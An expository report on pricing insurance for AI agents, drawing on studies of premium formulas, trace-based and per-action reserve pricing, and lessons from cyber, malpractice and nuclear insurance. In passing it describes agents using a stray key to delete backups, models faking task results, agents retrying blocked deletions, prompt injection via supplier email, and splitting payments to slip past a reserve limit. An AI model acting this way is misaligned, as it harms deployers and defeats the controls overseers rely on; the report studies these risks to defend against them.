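Suppose a financial firm's agents take 2,000,000 actions a year, one action in 1,000,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $50,000. The firm can expect two losses a year, costing $100,000 in total. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 because the agents have narrow permissions, by 1.5 because mistakes in finance are expensive, and by 1.2 for accumulation, which gives $144,000. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is $144,000 ÷ 0.9, or $160,000.

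The formula leaves out the insurer's costs, such as sales and claims handling. If those made up another quarter of the premium, the firm would pay about $222,000.

Some of these inputs are much easier to find than others. An insurer can estimate severity from similar losses that didn't involve AI, since a leaked customer file costs about the same whether a person or an agent leaked it. It can also hire testers to attack the agent and see how much damage they can make it do. Trout and colleagues want model providers to share usage data with insurers to help them measure exposure, much as some cars transmit data on how far and how fast people drive them. Revenue is a poor substitute for usage data because two firms with the same revenue may use agents very differently.

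Probability is the hardest to estimate. Trout and colleagues suggest testing the agent under realistic conditions until there are enough claims to estimate it from, but ordinary tests are too small to detect rare failures. If an agent causes no loss in 3,000 test actions, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the loss rate is below about one in 1,000 actions. At that rate, the formula would give a premium of $160 million. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000,000, the insurer would need about 3 million actions without a loss.

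Testing only the dangerous actions reduces the number of tests needed. If one action in 1,000 is a large payment and the others are harmless, 3,000 tests of large payments without a failure would be enough to support the original estimate. But the insurer has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Before April 2026, few testers would have thought to check whether a coding agent might find a key in an unrelated file and use it to delete a company's backups.

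Tests also measure how often an agent fails, but an insurer's costs depend on how many of those failures lead to paid claims. If only 41% of harms led to a payment, as in the hotel example, the financial firm's premium would fall from $160,000 to about $66,000. An insurer that charged for every failure would lose customers to one that charged only for the claims it expected to pay. So even with a perfect test of the agent, an insurer wouldn't know what to charge for intrusions that victims never notice.

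### When a 25% discount pays for a control

Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less when customers install better safeguards, and cite cyber insurers that offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security. A 25% discount would save the financial firm $40,000 a year on its $160,000 premium. A safeguard that costs less than this would pay for itself through the discount alone. A more expensive one can still be worthwhile if it also prevents losses that the policy doesn't cover.

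But a fixed discount may be too small. Suppose a control costs $60,000 a year and halves the chance of a loss. Under the formula, the premium would fall by $80,000, so the firm would gain $20,000 by installing the control. A 25% discount would save the firm only $40,000, so it would lose $20,000 and would probably leave the control out. If it installed the control anyway, the insurer would keep the rest of the benefit unless a competitor offered a better price.

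A discount is also less likely to cover the cost of a control for small customers, who may pay nearly as much for it as a large company but have much lower premiums. The hotel pays $1,000 a year for cover without approvals, and approving large orders costs it $400. A 25% discount saves it only $250, so the discount would have to exceed 40% to change its decision. Approvals cut the hotel's expected losses by 90%, so an insurer that could verify them could easily afford a discount that large.

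### What underwriters ask, and what AIUC-1 tests

To set the system factor, an underwriter needs to know what the agent is allowed to do. Zhu argues that permissions matter more than the underlying model, because the same model is much riskier when it can move money than when it only drafts text under supervision. The underwriter should therefore ask whether the agent can pay, write to outsiders, change live systems or make decisions about people, and who must approve these actions first. Zhu's paper is conceptual, with no loss data or premium calculations, so it provides no evidence of how much each permission should add to the price.

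Trout and colleagues list similar questions: whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, whether it serves customers or only staff, who is responsible for it, and whether that person can explain its safeguards. They would also like to know how often human reviewers override the agent. This could help in checking whether a manager really reads the orders. A manager who has approved 2,000 orders in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not reading them.

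They mention the "rule of two" as a safeguard, under which an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. The hotel's purchasing agent would break this rule if it read suppliers' emails, could see the hotel's account details and placed orders. A hidden instruction in one email could then lead it to send money to a thief.

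Zhu suggests policy terms that would keep the answers true after the sale. One requires "documented human confirmation" or an equivalent control for important transactions, external messages and changes to code or passwords. Another requires the customer to tell the insurer when giving an agent more autonomy or removing an approval step. If the hotel promised approvals and then switched them off, its insurer might refuse to pay for the chairs. Zhu warns against making the term so strict that a trivial lapse cancels the cover.

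Another term makes payment conditional on the customer preserving prompts, logs and approval records "where reasonably available". This gives a customer with good records a reason to keep them, but it has less effect on one that never recorded anything. The insurer would do better to require specific records when it sells the policy.

An insurer can rely on a certificate instead of investigating every customer from scratch. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company released in 2025, is a security, safety and reliability standard for businesses that use AI agents. To be certified, a company must have specified safeguards and reach minimum scores in quarterly tests. To limit made-up answers, for example, the standard requires filters that check claims against sources, and an outside evaluator tests the result. By contrast, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing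 AI, does not mention made-up answers.

The company also revises AIUC-1 every quarter, which suits a fast-changing technology but gives customers requirements that keep changing. The standard doesn't cover safeguards at the cloud companies and model providers that the agent depends on. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who acknowledge the conflict of interest. They say that co-authors from other organizations checked it for fairness but took no position on whether AIUC-1 is better.

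An insurer can use a certificate to decide whether to consider a customer, but not to set the price, because certified agents can do very different work. Trout and colleagues give the example of one that trades shares and another that summarizes documents for a law firm. The test scores behind the certificate are more useful for pricing, though someone still has to show that agents with better scores lead to fewer or smaller claims.

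### Pricing from the agent's trace

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to price each episode, which combines a customer, a task and the trace of the agent's actions. The same command to delete a file may be harmless in a test folder and ruinous in a bank's payment system, so a single price for every user would be badly wrong for most of them.

The method sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it can affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly the agent caused it. The score for how hard the action is to undo multiplies the others, so an action that changes nothing counts as no risk. The method combines the average action score with the worst ones to score the whole trace, and converts the result into a chance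 of a claim.

The expected claim also depends on the policy. Suppose the hotel's policy would pay $25,000 of a $40,000 loss that has a 2% chance of happening. If the method reduces the payment by a fifth because the agent's role may be hard to prove, the expected claim is 2% × 80% × $25,000, or $400. The premium is that amount plus a margin and a charge for unusually bad outcomes.

Xu and colleagues compared ways to price insurance for an AI agent, using 25,000 simulated episodes with four types of customer. The average pricing error was $17,700 per episode when every user of an agent paid the same price, and $569 when the price reflected the customer, the task and the trace of the agent's actions. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. In the simulation, low-risk customers then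 stopped buying and the price rose for everyone else.

The $569 figure is weak evidence of how accurate real premiums would be. The researchers tested the prices against losses they had generated with their own rules, using the same information about customers and traces that went into the prices. The result therefore shows that a detailed price fits those losses better than a flat price does, but not that the rules are right.

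They also used 1,000 traces from real coding agents, but still had to assign the customers and the dollar losses. When they asked for human review or another control only where the expected saving exceeded its cost, the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes fell by 72%, to $3,100. This policy intervened in 18.8% of episodes, while a panel of AI reviewers intervened in 51.3% to achieve the same reduction. Better pricing without these interventions left the worst losses unchanged because it only changed who paid for them.

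A separate test on 5,000 real traces better shows how well the method predicts failure. Given one failed run and one successful run, its score rated the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions was right about 68% of the time. Xu and colleagues prefer their simpler score because a customer or claims adjuster can see how it works. An insurer would want much better accuracy than either before charging one customer ten times as much as another.

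Experts accepted 295 of the 300 economic labels they reviewed, but Xu and colleagues say this supports the labels' logic, not the size of the losses. They based the dollar amounts on public incidents, including 31 with known costs, because no closed insurance claims for agents were available. They present their results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

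Insurers can reasonably use simulated losses to rank customers. If real losses are all twice as large as the simulated ones, every premium doubles but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can be wrong, however, if the errors differ between customers. For example, a financial firm's agent might cause the largest losses, but the firm's contracts with its clients might prevent most of those losses from becoming claims.

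The method also applies only to an agent with a defined job and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past episodes an insurer needs grows with the number of trace features it must consider. An agent that can do anything has no clear limit on those features, so Xu and colleagues consider it uninsurable by this method. An insurer could cover such an agent only for listed tasks, which would also give the customer a reason to restrict the agent.

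### Charging each action against a reserve

An agent's trace can show an insurer what the agent did, but only after any damage, such as a deleted database, is done. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes pricing each action before it happens. The agent never receives the password to the database or payment system. It sends each proposed action to a separate program, which makes a cautious estimate of its cost. If enough money remains in a fixed reserve, the program deducts the cost and carries out the action. Otherwise, it does something safer, such as recording the proposal or asking a person.

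With a reserve of $1,000, for instance, an agent might make three changes priced at $300 each. The program would block a fourth because only $100 would be left. The program does not refund the reserve when an action turns out to be harmless, because the reserve measures how much risk the agent has taken.

If the cost estimates are sound, this gives a limit on losses for the whole job. Suppose each action has at most a 0.1% chance of costing more than the program set aside for it. Over 50 actions, the chance that any of them does so is at most 5%, so the total loss stays within the reserve in at least 95% of jobs. Sound estimates again require data on real losses.

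Chen measured the reserve needed before the program allowed half of the agent's proposed authority, with more serious actions weighted more heavily. The reserve was 289 units for simulated customer refunds, 576 for recorded retail tasks, 1,014 for airline tasks and 6,457 for database work. The 22-fold range is plausible, since a company can limit a refund but may be unable to restore a deleted table. These figures are capital at risk, not annual premiums, and they are based on simulated or assumed losses.

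In a small live trial, three models worked on a real database with simulated losses. With a reserve of 500, the program prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs. A reserve of 6,500 was large enough for the program to let the agent delete a table still in use. Two OpenAI models deleted it in all five runs, but DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in only two because it didn't propose the deletion in the other three. DeepSeek's average loss was $540, compared with $1,350 for the others.

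Chen also tried to cheat the program. In an early version, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units and the program blocked it, but ten $50 coupons passed without using any reserve. The revised version adds up payments to the same customer, so it blocks the coupons too. An insurer would need a similar rule for spending limits, or the hotel's agent could buy 240 chairs through a series of small orders.

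This method could prevent many cases of misused access, but it works only on actions that pass through the program. An agent that finds a working password elsewhere, as the one at PocketOS did, can bypass the program. Chen's guarantee explicitly excludes stolen credentials. An insurer would still have to check that the deployer had closed off other routes.

### Could different models carry different premiums?

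Chen concludes from the live trial that an insurer should consider which model a customer uses. With the larger reserve, DeepSeek-V3.1's average loss from the table deletion was 60% lower than that of the two OpenAI models. With the smaller reserve, the program prevented the loss every time, whichever model was used. A strict limit on what an agent can do may therefore leave insurers little reason to vary premiums by model.

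Where limits are looser, an insurer might test how often each model cheats on its tasks, for example by faking a result. Premiums should differ by much less than the cheating rates, because cheating often causes no loss and is only one cause of losses. Suppose models A, B and C cheat in 2%, 8% and 40% of test runs, and a customer using model B has expected losses of $1,000 a year. The table shows how switching models would change those losses if cheating caused a tenth of them, and if it caused all of them. It assumes that each act of cheating costs the same and that other losses don't change.

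| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected loss if cheating causes a tenth | Expected loss if cheating causes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $925 | $250 |
| B | 8% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| C | 40% | $1,400 | $5,000 |

Model C cheats 20 times as often as model A, but in the first case it costs only about one and a half times as much to insure. To choose between the two columns, an insurer would need to know how often cheating leads to a claim, which can't be worked out from the cheating rate alone.

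The ranking may also change with the task. In Chen's trial, GPT-5.4-mini made the most further attempts after the program blocked it from deleting a table, averaging two per run. It made the fewest on a task to clean up old records. These differences are uncertain because each task had only five runs, but they are a good reason to test a model on the customer's own tasks before setting a premium.

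Large and consistent differences between models could still justify insurers asking which model a customer uses, and perhaps charging more for the worst performers. Higher premiums would give deployers a reason to choose a safer model and providers a reason to build one. But customers can often switch models by changing a single setting, so the policy would have to adjust the premium when they do. Otherwise, a company could buy cover while using a safer model and then switch to a cheaper, riskier one.

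### Fewer incidents for each use

A premium based on usage should fall if agents become safer. To estimate whether AI systems had become safer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company compared an index of public incidents with an index of use built from message counts, business spending and the volume of text that models processed. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

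Trout and colleagues, who report the estimate, say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The result held up when they checked how much it depended on particular data sources, but the index combines many kinds of misuse and harmful output and doesn't isolate cases where agents exceeded their permissions. They also think part of the fall may come from people learning where AI works reliably, in which case a new customer might not benefit at first.

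Even if the decline is real, insurers won't necessarily pay less, because the total number of incidents still quadrupled. An insurer that charged each company a fixed amount, regardless of how much it used AI, could have faced four times as many claims for the same income. Losses may also be getting larger. Trout and colleagues contrast Air Canada's refund dispute with a later suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company that says false statements in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. If the average loss grew fivefold while incidents per use fell by 80%, the expected loss per use would stay the same.

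### One failure, thousands of claims

An insurer's total losses normally become more predictable as it sells more policies, because few customers have a bad year at the same time. This no longer holds when many customers share a cause of loss. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through paid connections. A company's employees can all fall for the same fraudulent email, but a model provider can change the behavior of thousands of companies' agents in one release. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

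Suppose each policy costs an insurer an average of $1,000 in claims in a normal year, but there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty model raises that average to $50,000. The expected claim is $1,490 per policy. A formula in Xu and colleagues' paper shows that selling more policies can't reduce the variation that comes from a failure that affects all the policies at once. The standard deviation stays at about $4,900 per policy whether the insurer has 10,000 customers or a million.

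The accumulation factor is meant to charge for this, but 1.2 would be far too low here. The average claim in the worst 5% of years is $10,800. Adding 30% of that to the premium, as in one of Xu and colleagues' settings, would raise the charge before profit from $1,490 to $4,730, equivalent to a factor of about 3.2. In their simulation, the largest surcharge of this kind raised the share of cases in which premiums covered claims and administrative costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but it also led fewer customers to buy cover.

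A deployer can do little to reduce this part of its premium. It might keep a second provider's model ready, which Trout and colleagues say most application developers already do. This helps when the first model goes offline, but less when that model keeps running but behaves badly, because the deployer may not realize it should switch. The second model may also make different mistakes from the model the insurer tested.

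Other causes can affect customers of every provider. A court ruling could make thousands of deployers liable for something they had all been doing. Agents from different companies could also react to one another, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full time, and insurers have no history to use in estimating how often they happen. For now, insurers mostly rely on exclusions and low limits.

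Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that. For comparison, they estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage caused tens of billions of dollars in American losses, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, about $150 billion. They suggest that leading AI developers insure one another through a jointly owned fund, that investors take on some of the risk through bonds, and that governments cover the largest losses. Without such arrangements, premiums include nothing for harm above the policy's limit, so a company earns no discount for making such harm less likely.

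## What older insurance lines show about premiums and safety

A premium that reflects an AI agent's risk reduces harm only if deployers respond to it. Insurers have sold too little cover for agents to show whether deployers respond, but cyber, malpractice, nuclear and car insurers have tried to influence their customers' behavior for decades. Nobody assigned insurance at random in any of these fields, so every apparent success has other possible explanations.

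### Loss ratios in cyber insurance

A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims, here including legal defense. Trout and colleagues compared loss ratios at the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. The quarter of groups with the lowest ratios averaged 29%. Yearly averages ranged from 16% for the best quarter of groups to 101% for the worst. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. They argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such differences, and that careful selection of customers, mandatory controls and security advice also reduced claims.

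But sorting insurers by their results produces a gap even when they are all equally good. If the loss ratios of 20 such insurers varied by luck around 60%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the five luckiest would average about 30% and the five unluckiest about 90%. A few enormous claims would widen the gap in a bad year like 2020, even if no insurer had improved its customers' security. The gap would be better evidence that insurers improve security if the same insurers stayed near the top every year. Trout and colleagues name two insurers with low reported ratios, Corvus and Beazley. Both provide security services along with insurance, but they may also have attracted safer customers.

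A loss ratio also falls when prices rise. If an insurer doubles its prices and pays the same claims, the ratio halves. Green's *The era of cyber insurance repricing has closed* reports that American cyber premiums grew from about $2.8 billion in 2020 to $7.2 billion in 2022, and describes surging rates and tighter terms. Fitch Ratings put the market's loss ratio at 43% in 2022 and 44% in 2023, and attributed the good results partly to the earlier price increases (Insurance Journal, 2024).

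### Did cyber insurers improve security?

Buying insurance seems to prompt some spending on security. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body funded by insurers, cites a survey in which 76% of companies said they had increased their cybersecurity investments to apply for cover. The figure is self-reported, and higher spending doesn't necessarily mean fewer breaches.

Researchers who have studied insurers' documents are more skeptical. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined policies and pricing rules that insurers had filed with American state regulators. They found that a customer's assets or revenue affected the premium most, more than any particular security control, although good security could earn a discount of up to 25%. Romanosky has since co-authored the report by Trout and colleagues, which is more hopeful about what insurers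 could do.

Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, interviewed underwriters and reviewed regulatory filings. They found that premiums depended on security, but that insurers often relied on customers' self-reported answers and worried that these were wrong. Adriko and Nurse (2024) compared insurers' application forms with three recognized security standards and found that the forms left out many of the recommended controls, especially for governance and incident response. Wolff's history of cyber insurance, *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), argues that insurers never gathered good enough data to learn which precautions work.

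These studies describe what insurers ask and charge. They don't measure how often insured companies suffer breaches, so they can't rule out that insurance reduces them. Some of the evidence also predates the ransomware surge. After the surge, insurers came to agree on minimum controls such as multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password). Trout and colleagues think insurers could have limited the surge by requiring such controls earlier.

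More recent evidence still shows weak incentives. The Geneva Association says that insurers struggle to tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones, and that 32.5% of policyholders in one survey didn't know of any free risk management services in their policy. Trout and colleagues report that policies cover only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach, so the company has a strong reason to protect itself whatever its premium.

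Competition can weaken the incentives further. In 2024, cyber premiums fell for the first time, by 7%, while the number of claims rose by almost 40%, according to the association of American state insurance regulators (NAIC, 2025). Risk & Insurance's *The Cyber Insurance Conundrum* warns that construction firms may now get policies with minimal controls against payment fraud. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Market Reaches Decade-Low Pricing as Claims Surge 22%*, the broker Aon reported that its clients' most important controls had improved by 9% even though insurers were asking for less documentation. Security can evidently improve without stricter paperwork, which makes it harder to credit insurers for the improvement.

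### Insured companies in Germany

A comparison from Germany looks more favorable. Losses of companies with cyber insurance rose by about 70% over four years, while the cost of cybercrime to the economy rose by 250%, according to Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025). The two figures come from different sources, although Trout and colleagues describe the comparison as a survey of German businesses. The 70% comes from insurance industry data, and the 250% is attributed by Allianz to a survey by Bitkom (2024), the German digital industry association. The survey covers data theft, industrial espionage and sabotage, and a normal cyber policy doesn't cover much of that damage.

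The 250% is also hard to reproduce. Bitkom's total for damage to companies rose from €223.5 billion in 2021 to €266.6 billion in 2024, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Businesses endured approximately €267 billion in detrimental consequences due to cyberattacks*. That is a 19% increase, so Allianz presumably used a different measure or starting year. Insurance payments rose by almost 50% in 2023 alone, to €180 million, according to the German insurers' association in *Mehr Cyberschäden durch verschärfte IT-Bedrohungslage* (2024), so the choice of years could change the result considerably.

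Even if both figures are right, comparing the percentages directly overstates the difference. A 250% rise makes losses 3.5 times as large and a 70% rise makes them 1.7 times as large, so the economy's losses roughly doubled relative to the insured companies' losses. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) instead divides the 250% increase by the 70% increase to get a "resilience gap of more than 3:1".

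Some of the gap probably reflects who buys insurance. An Allianz executive says in the longer report that buyers tend to be aware of risk and more willing to invest in security. Such companies might have had smaller losses even without insurance.

Attackers may also move from insured companies to easier victims. Michael Daum, who heads cyber claims at Allianz Commercial, says they are "moving down the chain where companies are less well protected". Suppose criminals make 100 successful attacks a year, half of them on insured companies. If better controls at insured companies shift 30 of those attacks to uninsured ones, insured companies would suffer 20 attacks and uninsured companies 80. The 60% fall among insured companies would make insurance seem to reduce attacks, but the total would still be 100.

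This shift matters less for an agent that misuses its own access. If a control stops the agent from deleting its deployer's database, the agent won't look for another company's to delete. But in an intrusion, an agent searching for test answers could try a second server if the first turns out to be secure.

### When insurance attracts criminals

Cyber insurance can also increase the crime it covers. If a thief breaks into a company's computers and finds a policy that covers ransoms of up to $2 million, the thief knows how much to demand. A company that would have refused to pay with its own money may pay with the insurer's, and the payment funds further attacks. Economists call this third-party moral hazard, because the insurance changes the behavior of someone other than the policyholder.

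The history of ransomware is too pessimistic a guide to losses caused by an agent's mistake, like the deletion at PocketOS, because nobody profits from the damage and so insurance gives nobody a reason to cause more of it. It is a better guide to hijacked agents, because criminals could target companies whose policies refund stolen payments. To a lesser degree, insurance could also make sellers less careful about ordinary purchases. If the furniture workshop knows that the hotel's insurer pays for unwanted orders, it has less reason to call to confirm the order before making 240 chairs.

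Early detection may help less with agents than it has in cyber insurance. Allianz gives the example of a manufacturer that spends about €20,000 if it stops an attacker early and about €20 million if the attacker locks all its systems. A human attacker may need days to get that far. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, so an insurer could have prevented the loss only by requiring a control that acted beforehand.

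### Anesthesiology and the Closed Claims Project

Malpractice insurance for anesthesiologists is the most often cited success. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' confidential files on finished cases, looks for common causes of injury and recommends safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that anesthesiologists who adopted these practices received premium cuts of 15 to 25%, and that deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s.

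Better equipment could explain part of the improvement. During the 1980s hospitals adopted pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood through a finger clip, and capnographs, which measure carbon dioxide in the breath and can reveal a misplaced breathing tube. Tinker and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 of the project's claims for *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps* (1989) and judged that additional monitors would have prevented about 32% of the injuries. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which can make an accident look easier to prevent than it was.

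Later claims provide weaker evidence that the monitors improved safety. In *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (2006), Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving the most severe injuries fell from 1975 to 2000, but that the decline seemed unrelated to the growing use of the two monitors. Training, drugs and surgical practice also changed over those years, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

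Equipment and insurance may also have worked together. The insurance claims in the project helped show which monitors were worth buying, and lower premiums rewarded doctors for using them. In that case, the insurers who shared their files deserve some of the credit for the equipment's benefit.

The size of the improvement is also disputed. Lagasse, in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* (2002), estimated about one anesthesia-related death per 13,000 anesthetics, a much higher rate than one in 100,000. Estimates depend heavily on whether researchers count only deaths caused by anesthesia alone or also those to which it contributed.

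Trout and colleagues also report that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. That share can fall simply because minor claims increase. For example, if 56 of 100 claims are severe, adding 75 minor claims lowers the severe share to 32% with no fewer severe injuries. The fall in premiums is better evidence of fewer claims, because premiums fell even though the average payment per successful claim rose.

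The project's method would suit AI agents. If 20 insurers each see five cases of an agent finding and using a stray password, each may treat its five as bad luck, but anyone who reads all 100 will see a pattern and can recommend a remedy.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from, but they relied on engineers and inspections of each site. By the 1970s, according to Trout and colleagues, they put the risk of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor operates. A government report from the period put it at one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, those rates work out to one incident every four years and one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was roughly right.

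Inspections also affected prices. Trout and colleagues, citing Gudgel (2023), write in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* that premiums have long differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. For the hotel, a discount that large would just cover the cost of approving orders.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Plant owners realized they had large uninsured risks to their own property. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, accredits training and shares incident reports. A mutual insurer, which its customers own, supports the system with premium discounts. Because careful owners help pay for the accidents of careless ones, they have a reason to press each other to operate safely.

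Serious incidents then declined sharply, and nuclear insurers kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. But federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. There were too few accidents to tell how much of the decline came from insurance.

Victims' right to sue was probably not the main incentive for nuclear operators to run their plants safely. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what an operator owes the public after an accident. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that owners pay premiums for $500 million of private liability coverage, which is part of a total pool of more than $16 billion. The economist Heyes argues that the act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside the plant. But operators still stood to lose a very valuable reactor. If the same holds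 for AI agents, insurance will do more to protect deployers' own databases than other people's servers.

### Crash ratings for cars

Car insurers improved safety by paying for research. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in cars from 1995 to 1999, and attribute much of this to designs that the ratings prompted. Federal safety rules became stricter over the same period, so the ratings can't account for all of the improvement.

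In 2011, Teoh and Lund, researchers at the institute, found much lower death rates in real crashes for cars with good side-crash ratings than for cars with poor ones. Nobody has yet shown that AI agents with better test scores cause fewer or smaller claims.

Crash ratings work mainly through car buyers, who can compare cars before choosing one. Manufacturers then redesign their cars to score better. A public rating of agents could influence model providers in the same way, even if premiums barely varied between AI models.

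### What the successes had in common

The successful lines shared five conditions, most of which cyber insurance lacked for years. The list is a reasonable guess about what matters rather than a tested theory, because it draws on few cases and people tend to study successes more than failures.

| Condition | In the successful lines | AI agents now |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who bears the loss | Doctors owed damages for malpractice, and nuclear operators could lose their own plants | Mostly met for damage to a deployer's own business, but not for intrusions |
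| Insurers pool their claims | Anesthesiologists, nuclear operators and car insurers all shared data | Not met |
| Insurers can check precautions | Inspectors could see monitors, reactors and car designs | Partly met |
| The technology changes slowly | Lessons stayed useful for years | Not met |
| Insurers can refuse cover that the customer needs | Nuclear operators had to insure by law, and most doctors needed cover to work in hospitals | Partly met |

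Weil and colleagues write that liability rules drive the demand for insurance in many industries. In American factories, for example, states clarified employers' liability and required insurance for injured workers. Injury rates then halved between 1926 and 1945, although machinery also improved. A deployer that expects never to pay for its agent's intrusions has little reason to insure against them or to accept an insurer's conditions.

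The lack of pooled claims data is the easiest gap to close. American insurers have an exemption from antitrust law that lets them share this data, but they have been reluctant to do so, which Trout and colleagues blame on competition. Cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021, and lawyers' control of breach investigations limits what anyone can learn from an attack. Data on agents' mistakes should be easier to share, because a record of how often agents misread instructions would help criminals less than a list of security holes.

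Insurers can verify an agent's permissions more easily than a manager's attention, though they also have to consider the cost of checking. A nuclear insurer can send engineers to every site, but an insurer that charges a hotel $1,000 a year needs automatic checks.

The hardest condition to meet is that the technology changes slowly enough for lessons from past claims to stay useful. An anesthesiologist in 1995 could still use a lesson from a 1985 claim, because patients' bodies had not changed. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing, deploying and learning from a technology takes about eight months for agents, ten years for cars and 50 years for nuclear plants. They see the short cycle as an advantage because improvements can spread quickly. Lessons from tests and reported incidents can spread this way, but claims arrive too late. Lessons about permissions and backups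 should last longer than lessons about a particular model, because they apply whichever model a deployer uses.

Insurers can refuse to cover agents, and many now exclude AI. An executive told S&P Global that her company still declines cyber risks when the price is too low. But a refusal changes what a business does only if the business can't operate without insurance. No general law requires businesses to insure their agents, so a business that dislikes an insurer's conditions can usually run its agents uninsured. Large customers could change this by requiring proof of cover from their suppliers, as many already do for other kinds of liability.

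## Evidence on whether firms hide incidents when disclosure is costly

In theory, a company that deploys an AI agent can sometimes save money by not finding out what the agent did, or by keeping quiet once it knows. Most of the evidence on whether companies do this comes from data breaches, medicine and pollution. A company can hide an incident by keeping no records, deleting them early, putting lawyers in charge of the investigation, paying the victim for silence, describing a serious incident as harmless, or giving its insurer false answers. Keeping few records is usually legal, but a company that lies to its insurer can lose its cover.

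### Breach investigations that leave no report

After a data breach, a company usually hires specialists to find out how the attackers got in. If customers then sue, a court may order the company to hand over the specialists' report. American law protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Many companies therefore have a law firm hire and direct the specialists, hoping that these protections will cover the report.

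Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drew on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 breach lawyers whose answers they analyzed always encouraged a final written report, and about half told investigators as standard practice not to write one. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report. One lawyer estimated that three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before that ruling, and that at least three-quarters produced none afterward. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

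When lawyers did allow a report, they limited what it said. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs, and an investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether the report could call a server vulnerable. Lawyers also avoided written recommendations because, if investigators list nine improvements and the company makes only three, victims of its next breach can use the other six as evidence against it. Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the breaches with the most to teach were less likely to be documented.

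Insurers almost never received anything in writing. One broker said that lawyers showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them take photographs. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, reports that one of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. Insurers mostly accepted this because they also pay for any lawsuit, so a damaging document hurts them too. Some interviewees thought that insurers also feared losing customers if they asked for more. Ben-Shahar and Logue expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions work, but these insurers often sent breached customers straight to a law firm, which then withheld what it learned about the breach from the insurer.

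The interviews can't show how common these practices are or how they affect security. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, while investigators compared it to a game of telephone, and nobody measured which companies were breached again. Most interviewees thought companies still tested their security before a breach because the benefits outweighed the legal risk. That counts against the strongest form of the theory, since these companies kept looking for problems even though they wrote less down.

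The lawyers' fear has some basis. *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider* (2025) discusses 12 disputes since 2015 over breach consultants' material, and courts ordered disclosure in nine. The companies that kept the material private had run two separate investigations, one to advise their lawyers and one to fix the problem. But Woods and colleagues point out that few breaches lead to lawsuits, and that many of those lawsuits settle before the two sides exchange evidence. A company that always avoids a report therefore gives up the lessons of every breach to protect itself against court-ordered disclosure, which is uncommon.

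Lawyers can do less to keep an agent's trace from being disclosed. Software records the trace as the agent works, before anyone calls a lawyer, so a company will struggle to argue that the trace itself is legal advice. A company that doesn't want a damaging trace has to delete it in time or never record it.

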